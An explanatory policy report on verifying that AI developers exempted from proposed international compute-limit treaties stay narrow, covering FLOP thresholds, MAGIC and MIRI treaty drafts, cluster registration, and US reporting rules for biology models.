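# How a treaty body could verify that exempted domain-specific AI developers stay narrow

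## The exemption and the four claims a verifier would have to check

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose models, which can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment without a separate system for each task. Private companies make most of them, in competition with one another. Some writers on AI policy want a treaty that would allow only a joint project, a single international organisation answerable to its member states, to build frontier general-purpose AI. They worry that this race will end in a system nobody can control. A monopoly would remove the race and leave the project free to slow down when its own tests went badly.

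Most AI development has little to do with that race. A university group that predicts protein shapes, or a startup that forecasts the weather, trains a domain model, meaning a model for tasks in one field. The proposals would exempt these developers and let them continue. The treaty body, the international organisation that checks whether states and developers follow the agreement, would then have to determine whether a firm that claims the exemption is still building narrow models.

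### The exemption in the MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and unusually blunt version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Under MAGIC, one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, which a footnote suggests setting at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Member states would order cloud companies to block anything larger, on the assumption that those companies already track the size of their customers' training runs.

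In the paper's account, narrow AI would "flourish", and the ban would not touch fields such as medical imaging and fraud detection. But the paper contains no test of narrowness, only a FLOP limit. Read literally, the proposal permits a small general-purpose chatbot and bans a very large model that works only on proteins. It is only a sketch, and Hausenloy and his co-authors explicitly leave the detailed enforcement rules to others, so a treaty would still need a test of narrowness.

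Related proposals go a little further. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) keeps the 10^24 FLOP limit, which it describes as "around the size of ChatGPT", and adds a lower "danger threshold" above which a developer would have to show a regulator evidence of safety. MAGIC would leave developers below that threshold alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. It allows larger runs outside the project if the developer gets approval and accepts oversight to verify that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This condition does restrict what the model can do, but it covers only one dangerous ability and applies only above the limit.

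The essay Keep the Future Human offers an actual definition, in a passage on legal liability: narrow AI has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which its makers designed and trained it. This is a reasonable description of what most people mean. An inspector could not do much with it, because it runs together what the developer intended, what went into the training and what came out. (The draft treaty of 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has carve-outs of its own.)

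### Training, weights and FLOP

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, and anyone who has the file can copy it. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning continues this process from weights that are already trained, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original run. A drug company that wants a chemistry assistant can therefore download a language model whose maker has published the weights and fine-tune it on chemistry, rather than pay to train one from scratch.

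A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, and the total over a training run is the standard measure of the run's size. Most large models today are transformers, a design that reads its input as a string of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in a protein model it is typically a single amino acid. For a transformer there is a handy approximation:

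training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The 6 comes from two stages. To produce an output, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this formula instead of measured chip time, which varies with how engineers implement the training.

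For example, one version of the widely used protein model ESM-2 has 652 million parameters and was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026, *HyPLM Technical Report*). Training it took about 6 × 652 million × 1.0 trillion = 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so about 250 such runs would fit under MAGIC's limit.

The same table also gives the ESM-2 developers' own figure of 1.6 × 10^22, about four times higher, which they estimated from the number of chips and the days those chips ran. Neither figure was falsified. They differ because an estimate from chip time depends on how hard the chips were working, which the formula doesn't include. Under a treaty limit of 10^22, the same run would be legal or illegal depending on the method, so the treaty has to name the method.

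Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute, even when researchers publish their model and have nothing to hide. The ESM-2 papers never stated the training FLOP for the 150-million-parameter version, so *ProtModernBERT* (2026) had to reconstruct it. Its range is narrow, from 9 × 10^20 to 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, but the upper figure assumes 500,000 training steps, and a million steps would have taken twice as much compute.

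### What "remains narrow" amounts to

A developer who tells the treaty body that it has stayed narrow is making four claims at once, and they need different evidence.

1. The size claim: the training run was below the compute threshold.
2. The data claim: the developer trained the model only on data from its field.
3. The ability claim: the finished model cannot do general tasks.
4. The completeness claim: the developer has no other model or training run that it has not declared.

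A model can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Biohub's *ESM3*, a successor to ESM-2 that generates new proteins, has 98 billion parameters. Its makers used over 10^24 FLOP to train it, which they believed was the most compute anyone had ever applied to a biological model. ESM3 satisfies the data claim because its training material was protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function, none of which would teach it to draft a contract. But it fails the size claim under MAGIC's limit.

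Whether a model passes can also depend on whether the declaration form requires the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed in training. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, reports 771 billion unique training tokens. With that number, the formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the limit. But the formula requires tokens processed, including repeats. ESM3's published compute total implies about 1.7 trillion of these, which would put the model over the limit.

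*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemistry assistant made by fine-tuning Gemma-2, a general language model whose weights Google had published, for drug development. The largest version has 27 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on 67 billion tokens. By the formula, that took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of MAGIC's limit. Wang and colleagues tested two variants of this size and the original Gemma-2 on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge with 14,079 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and history. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

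| Model (27 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning data | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, the starting point | none for drug development | 75.38% |
| TxGemma-Chat | 30% therapeutic, 70% general | 73.87% |
| TxGemma-Predict | therapeutic only | 53.60% |

TxGemma-Chat is a general assistant with added knowledge of pharmacology. It satisfies the size claim if only fine-tuning is counted, but fails the data and ability claims. Whether TxGemma-Predict is narrow enough depends on the threshold the treaty sets. Its fine-tuning data came entirely from its field, and it lost a lot of general knowledge, but it kept more than half of its margin over guessing on subjects that no drug dataset covers. This multiple-choice score probably overstates its general ability, since Wang and colleagues report that its conversation deteriorates when a prompt departs from the expected format.

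A treaty body also cannot assume that specialised training will remove a model's other abilities. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2, another general language model, for chemistry raised its score on university-level chemistry from 79.17 to 83.33 and left its ability to solve school mathematics problems intact.

TxGemma-Predict satisfies the data claim only if the claim covers the fine-tuning and ignores what Gemma-2 had already learned from general text. The size claim has the same problem. The table in the *HyPLM Technical Report* includes DPLM, a protein model that continues from ESM-2's weights. Its training comes to 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP for the final stage alone, or 4.3 × 10^21 with the parent model, about 11 times as much. A treaty would have to count the parent model's training. Otherwise the data claim would mean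 little, since a developer could fine-tune a general model on a little chemistry and truthfully report that all of its own training data was chemistry.

However, honest developers have good scientific reasons to start from general models, and a strict rule on parentage would require them to give up a method that works. TxGemma-Predict beat or came close to the best specialised models on 50 of 66 drug-development tasks. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) built ether0 by further training the general model Mistral-Small-24B on 640,730 chemistry problems. They found that it exceeded frontier models and human experts at designing molecules, and that it needed much less data than comparable specialised models.

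The completeness claim differs from the others because no test of ESM3 or TxGemma could provide evidence about it. A firm's protein model may pass every check while the firm runs a second project that it never mentioned. Evidence about that project has to come from other sources, such as chips, bills, premises or staff.

### Four ways of checking

Four verification methods recur in existing law and arms control. Declarations are a developer's or a state's own reports of its sites, chips, training runs or models. Model registration is the entry of each model in an official list, with facts that let an inspector identify and check it later. Under cloud reporting, companies that rent out computing power must report who their customers are and how much they use. In spot inspections, inspectors go at short notice to a declared site that the treaty body has chosen wholly or partly at random. Declarations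 and registration start with what the developer reports, while cloud reporting and spot inspections can provide evidence beyond the developer's own account.

### Many small developers instead of a few large ones

Most work on verifying AI agreements has focused on targets other than exempted domain-specific developers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) in effect ask how the United States and China could each check that the other is complying with an agreement, and they assume that the cheater is a state with ample resources. Their options fit that assumption and include inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, partial re-runs of declared work in a facility that both sides trust, and secure processors attached to the chips. They consider leaving out sites with few chips, but warn that a determined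 state could spread a large run over many sites, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. They name less capable adversaries as a subject for future work.

The exempted sector includes more than 360 models in biology alone, according to the dataset that Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) describe in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage*. It also includes models for chemistry, weather, materials and medical imaging. Many of the sector's developers are university groups and startups with no compliance department. For the frontier, by comparison, Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

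Most exempted developers are also presumably honest, since a company that makes money from protein design has little reason to build a secret chatbot. When violators are rare, a check can flag more honest developers than violators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 exempted developers are breaking the rules, and that a check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 violators and about 50 honest developers. The same check on 30 honest frontier laboratories would produce one or two false alarms, few enough for a treaty body to investigate carefully.

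In the larger group, catching every violator adds one correct alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% removes about 45 false ones. Each false alarm might mean a visit, a legal bill and a delayed project for a developer that had done nothing wrong. A frontier laboratory can absorb that, but a six-person lab may stop training models.

There is also an argument for tolerating more misses here. A small developer that slips past the checks will usually have trained a small model, while one missed run at the frontier could be the event the treaty exists to prevent. This argument weakens with time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on compute does not pause progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that can be trained with a given number of FLOP. Protein models show this effect. Lin, Zhou and Zhou's HyPLM-Flash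 took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP to train and statistically tied, at predicting the effects of mutations, with a model that had taken 2.1 × 10^22. If general-purpose models come to need less compute in the same way, a run of a size that is too small to worry about when the treaty enters into force may become a concern later. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold over time, which would subject more small, honest developers to the checks.

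## The carve-outs for medicine and driving in a draft treaty of 2025

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the full text of a draft treaty and a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that using present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would most likely be catastrophic. Their draft would halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades.

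The draft has no joint project, at least at the start. It mentions an internationally monitored project only among the conditions that might one day justify lifting the halt. But a firm that trains protein models would be in much the same position with or without a joint project. It may not build frontier general-purpose AI, its own work is supposed to continue, and a treaty body has to tell the two apart. To do that, MAGIC offers only a FLOP limit, and Forethought adds an approval rule for very large runs. The MIRI draft specifies who reports what to whom, who approves it and who can grant an exception, so its exemption is probably the most detailed one available.

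Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's treaty body, does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints. Either Council member can veto the treaty body's decisions.

### What Article IV requires at each size

Article IV sorts training runs by how much compute they use. A developer whose run uses less than 10^22 FLOP needs no permission and files no report, whatever the model is for. The drafters chose this figure partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and partly because models trained with less compute than this have so far looked harmless.

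If a training run would use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report it to the treaty body before it starts. The report includes all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The treaty body's staff get supervised access to the data, either at the training facility or through a secure system, and they can refuse the run if the developer holds data back. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes.

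The inspectors also check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved training methods that the treaty body maintains. The list's main purpose is to catch forbidden research. If a run uses a method that nobody knew before the agreement, someone probably broke the limits on AI research to find it. During the run, the treaty body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

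Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of a finished model above 10^23 FLOP. The lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, 50 to 100 of which had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no treaty can recall those files, but it might still prevent anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a developer learns a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late, whereas anyone can estimate training FLOP in advance. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model needs, so the drafters set the threshold for the ban somewhat below the FLOP used to train the strong open models of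 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP).

A run at the 10^24 limit would cost an estimated one million dollars. At the same rates, a run at 10^22, where inspectors from two governments must visit the building, would cost about ten thousand. For a small developer just above the 10^22 threshold, the approval could easily cost more than the computing.

### Sixteen chips and a register

A treaty body can apply these rules only if it knows where the chips are, so Article V covers any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners must keep these clusters in facilities that their governments have declared, where the treaty body coordinates the monitoring.

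The number 16 fits the FLOP thresholds. The drafters assume that the chips calculate in FP8, a fast number format with 8 bits per value, and that they achieve half of their theoretical speed. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in this format, twice its speed in the 16-bit format that defines an H100-equivalent. The arithmetic is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

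10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the reporting threshold in a week. Reaching the ban at 10^24 FLOP would take an impractical two years or so, a hundred times as long. Both times double with the 16-bit format. The drafters call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so most real runs would be slower.

The margin is much smaller for fine-tuning. The same 16 chips would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models in about 73 days. Many drug-development models start from a general model with public weights, so this limit matters most for telling a chemistry assistant from an upgraded general model.

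Each government must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the start of the agreement and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. The government must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the treaty body must approve the move.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, so academic groups would be right at the registration threshold. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so two servers would not have to be registered, but adding a third in the same building would mean registering all three. The draft gives this example, and read literally, the rule would apply even if the servers belonged to separate research groups that never worked together. The drafters expect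 that some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The carve-outs for medicine and driving are exceptions to the training limits in Article IV, and Article V has no equivalent. A drug company with 40 H100s would still appear in the register even if it had never trained anything above 10^22 FLOP and none of its models needed approval. Under Article VII it would also have to accept continuous on-site verification, which could mean cameras, resident inspectors, power measurements or repeat runs of its declared work. The treaty body can adapt the method to the site, and it gives sensitive sites more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

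A small cluster that its owner has not declared could be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can detect data centres down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A centre with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks like ordinary air conditioning from outside. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller centres, but a 16-chip cluster is more than 600 times smaller than that limit.

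MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. For company-owned clusters of this size, the register would depend on sales records, domestic police work, whistleblowers and the owners' honesty, with challenge inspections as a backstop. Small clusters might also be pooled for a larger run. The draft prohibits this, but the register alone would not reveal it.

### Biology models on the scale

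Developers of several protein and drug-development models have published enough detail to place the models on the draft's scale. The table treats each model as if its developer had trained it after the agreement took effect, with no carve-out. The times use the draft's assumptions for 16 H100s.

| Model | Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment under Article IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2, 150 million parameters | 9 × 10^20 to 1.0 × 10^21 | 16 to 18 hours | no report |
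| HyPLM-Flash | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days | no report |
| ESM-2, 652 million parameters | 3.9 × 10^21 or 1.6 × 10^22, depending on the method | 3 or 12 days | no report, or prior approval |
| TxGemma, 27 billion parameters (fine-tuning only) | 1.1 × 10^22 | 8 days | prior approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | over 10^24 | over 2 years | ban |

The draft doesn't settle which of the two estimates for the larger ESM-2 would count. It defines FLOP by the number of operations done and has a rule for different number formats (the higher count applies), but it has no rule for estimates based on chip time. MIRI lists this sort of accounting among the unsolved problems with FLOP thresholds.

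TxGemma barely exceeds the threshold, and only its fine-tuning counts. Gemma-2, the general model it was built on, would predate the agreement, so its training would be exempt. The draft treaty is less clear about fine-tuning a model trained after the agreement. Article IV sets its limits per training run, while the commentary on Article II describes them as covering the total operations used to train an AI. The original model's training would count only under the commentary's description.

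These are well-known models, and most domain models are presumably smaller, since the compute used by biology models varies enormously. So the treaty body would not read the training data of most of the sector's models, test their abilities, or have a list of them.

The draft doesn't require small models to be narrow. Anyone may train a general chatbot with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a general model can get approval if it uses listed techniques and the inspectors agree. The draft assumes that general models of this size are too weak to be dangerous. If that is right, a treaty body can mostly ignore whether models below 10^24 FLOP are narrow, and needs to check only larger models such as ESM3.

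### The discretionary exemption

ESM3's developer would have to seek permission under paragraph 4 of Article IV, which lets the treaty body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a carve-out can create a presumption that the treaty body will approve the run. For a run above 10^24 FLOP, it can lift the ban in return for oversight.

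The paragraph does not define medical technology or set a test of narrowness. MIRI's summary describes the carve-outs as for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the word "narrow" does not appear in the article itself. The Director-General has to decide whether an activity is safe, not whether it is narrow. A protein-design model can be narrow and still help someone make a toxin. A general assistant trained on a lot of pharmacology, as TxGemma-Chat was, might be safe even though it can also discuss tax law.

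Suppose a company wants to train a 10^25 FLOP model on medical records, journal articles and a large amount of ordinary text, because the ordinary text makes the model better at talking to patients. The company could reasonably argue that the model is medical technology. The treaty body would see the ordinary text in the training data, but paragraph 4 does not specify how much is allowed or which abilities the finished model must lack. Article XIII lets the treaty body test new models, but the purpose of those tests is to update the thresholds.

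There is a decent case for leaving decisions on applications to someone's judgement. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training, so a written rule about them could not settle an application in advance. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP in a single field are also rare enough for a small staff to read each application properly. And a fixed list of permitted fields would leave out useful ones the drafters had not thought of.

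This burdens the developer, who can't predict the answer. An earlier text, *Article IV*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more favorable to developers. It required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for a carve-out, and it treated 30 days without a response as approval of a run between the thresholds, although the treaty body could extend the period. In the November 2025 draft, either the United States or China can veto a carve-out alone, and a run needs written approval, with no deadline for a response. As written, the presumption of approval covers only the treaty body, so it is unclear whether a medical carve-out would also bind the American and Chinese inspectors.

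The later draft also gives trade secrets less protection. Under the earlier text, the treaty body would share information about a declared run only if it found a violation. Under the later one, it would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and Article X would forbid it to filter or withhold anything from them. The draft does include safeguards for the data, including access logs, protections against copying and a rule that inspectors may not take storage devices away. But a drug company's training data and code may be among its most valuable property, and officials from a rival's home country would be allowed to look at them.

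The versions published in 2026 keep the main features. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* retains all the main thresholds and the promise of carve-outs for "safe, application-specific AI activities", and refers readers to the longer report for the treaty's articles.

### Thresholds in other proposals

The MIRI draft needs a carve-out for ESM3 mainly because its ban has such a low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the thresholds in eight proposals. Four, including Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification methods, set no threshold because they deal with mechanisms rather than complete agreements. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two also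 limit the speed of a cluster, which Koopmanschap and Barten convert to H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training) | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
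| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

ESM3 was trained with a little over 10^24 FLOP, so it would need no permission under the other three proposals. Leaving a medical carve-out out of those proposals would affect hardly any biology labs. But the same thresholds would also let anyone train a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, without a licence.

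*A Narrow Path* partly deals with this by requiring developers to get a separate application licence after any change that increases a model's capabilities, however few FLOP the change took. Applied to TxGemma, such a rule would require assessing what the fine-tuning did to Gemma-2. That is closer to a test of narrowness than anything in the MIRI draft, but it is harder to check because somebody has to measure the model before and after.

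The higher cluster limits fit better with what outsiders can detect. The cap of about 10,000 H100-equivalents in *A Narrow Path* is roughly where satellite detection starts to fail, and Aguirre's cap is ten times higher. The MIRI drafters knew that larger clusters are easier to find, but they chose the low limit because they were more worried about setting it too high.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

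Finke objects to compute caps because a fixed number of FLOP yields a more capable model every year as algorithms and data improve. The same objection applies to all of these thresholds.

How fast this happens is disputed. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts the rate at about sixfold. The MIRI team then argued in a post that same month that it might be 60-fold for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. The 60-fold figure is sensitive to method. Scher replied to a critic that models released since July 2024 gave a median of 1.22 orders of magnitude (about 17-fold) and a weighted figure of 1.85 (about 70-fold).

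The disagreement matters because the treaty's two main thresholds are a hundredfold apart. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, an unreported run just under 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 FLOP models after 4.2 years. At sixfold it would take 2.6 years, and at 60-fold a little over one year. After that, anyone with 16 H100s could, in a week and without oversight, train the kind of model the draft now bans.

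The drafters have two replies. The first is that the thresholds can be changed. The treaty body proposes changes as the technology develops, using what it learns from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and from its own tests of new models. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change.

Their second reply is to slow the progress itself. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more powerful or much cheaper, and the technique list is supposed to keep any secret discoveries out of the larger approved runs. If these limits worked well, the thresholds would not have to fall very fast. The drafters worry most about sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two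 years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it might come with little warning.

The earlier text, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or efficient, with no exception for applied work. The November 2025 draft permits and encourages application-specific research, such as drug discovery, medical diagnostics and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

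A research group may not know in advance whether its work will also advance general-purpose AI. Protein models and language models are often both transformers, so a method that halves the cost of training one may well work on the other. A group could discover such a method while doing permitted research, and publishing it could make general-purpose AI cheaper to train. The draft leaves such cases to a research division of the treaty body, which can clarify what is permitted when researchers ask.

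Lowering the thresholds has a more direct effect, because a FLOP limit applies equally to models trained on proteins and on text. If the treaty body cut the reporting threshold threefold a year to match general-purpose progress, it would fall to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP after one year, and the larger ESM-2 would need prior approval by either estimate. At sixfold a year, the threshold would cover HyPLM-Flash after one year and every model in the biology table after two. The cluster limit would also have to fall. A threefold cut would take it from 16 H100-equivalents to about five, fewer than in a single eight-chip server.

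By then even small protein groups would need either written approval from two governments or a carve-out. The Director-General would decide many cases instead of a few, still without a written test of what counts as narrow.

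## Declarations: the US reporting rule for biology models and the count of who it covered

Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body would learn about most training runs from reports by developers and governments. The United States once had a smaller reporting duty of this kind, with a separate compute threshold for models trained on biological data. President Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

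To know whether the rule required it to report, a biology lab had to determine how much compute it used in training and what kind of data it trained on. An exempted developer would face the same two questions, although the rule was designed for national security and not to check whether a model was narrow.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as models trained on broad data that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

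A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on whether the model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had a separate reporting duty.

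The order left the exact technical conditions to the Commerce Department and set interim thresholds. A model fell under the reporting rule if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins.

The general threshold is a thousand times the biology threshold. At the rates the MIRI drafters used, a run at the general threshold would cost about $100 million and one at the biology threshold about $100,000. A startup or a well-funded university group could afford the latter.

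The order does not explain the figure of 10^23. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, takes the order's many biosecurity provisions as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern. On that view, a protein model deserves more attention per FLOP than a chatbot. The treaty proposals would instead give medical models more leeway than general ones. Both positions can be reasonable, because the order was aimed at biological weapons and the treaty proposals at superintelligence. But a government that wanted to guard against both would need two sets of rules for the same lab.

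The order was also unclear about whether it covered protein models. A model trained only on proteins is not trained on broad data and does not work in a wide range of contexts, so it arguably falls outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But the interim threshold applied to "any model" that exceeded it, and outside analysts read that as including protein models.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

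The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handled the reports, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning relevant models. This method works for well-known companies but would miss a biology startup that BIS had never heard of.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to answer any follow-up. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

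The proposal acknowledged the 10^23-operation threshold for biology models in one sentence but did not implement it, stating that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey". The proposed regulatory text lists only training runs above 10^26 operations and large computing clusters. The order's interim reporting duty formally remained in force, so a company with a large protein model still had to report, but it had no form, schedule or procedure comparable to those proposed for general models.

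BIS estimated the burden of the proposed rule at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents and gave no dollar figure. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. If all 15 were new respondents, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of work for one person.

The estimate does not apply to biology models. BIS certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small organisations, because only large ones could afford the necessary computing. That is true at 10^26 operations, but a small company can pay for 10^23. If staff time costs $100 an hour, 333 hours would cost $33,300, which is about 0.03% of the price of a run at the general threshold but a third of the price of one at the biology threshold.

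Universities might have had to report too. A university lab could read the order's word "companies" as excluding it, but the proposal defined the word to include any organised group of persons, such as an academic institution or research centre. This definition matters far more to biology than to frontier AI because universities make most published biology models.

Encode, an advocacy group, supported a separate threshold for biology in its comment on the proposal but asked BIS to define it more clearly. It also objected to the quarterly schedule, under which BIS might not hear about a serious incident for two and a half months. Under the same schedule, a lab could plan and finish a small training run before its next notification was due, since 16 H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

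### Revocation and what came afterwards

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce rule meant to carry it out had become final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024.

The nearest federal successor is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations.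 The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models and does not mention biology.

| Measure | Trigger for general models | Biology models | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | 10^23 operations | revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal (September 2024) | 10^26 operations | left to a separate survey | not final when the order behind it was revoked |
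| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | ability in cyber operations | not mentioned | in force, voluntary |

The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A cyber test would be unlikely to pick out a protein model in any case.

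Congress may restore mandatory reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities. After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year. But the June order does not require companies to report protein models of any size to the federal government.

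### How many models crossed the line

The companies' reports are not public because the law behind the survey treats the answers as confidential. However, the research group Epoch AI used published papers to work out which models the biology threshold would have caught. Its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) collected nearly a hundred models from surveys of the field, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads.

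They identified one biological model above 10^23 operations, the 100-billion-parameter protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which they estimated at about 6 × 10^23. Over a dozen others were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

The one model above the threshold came from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotech company. The Commerce proposal would have applied only to people and organisations in the United States or formed under its law. So at the start of 2024, the biology rule may not have covered any published model from an American developer. That changed within months, when the American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, whose training used over ten times the threshold.

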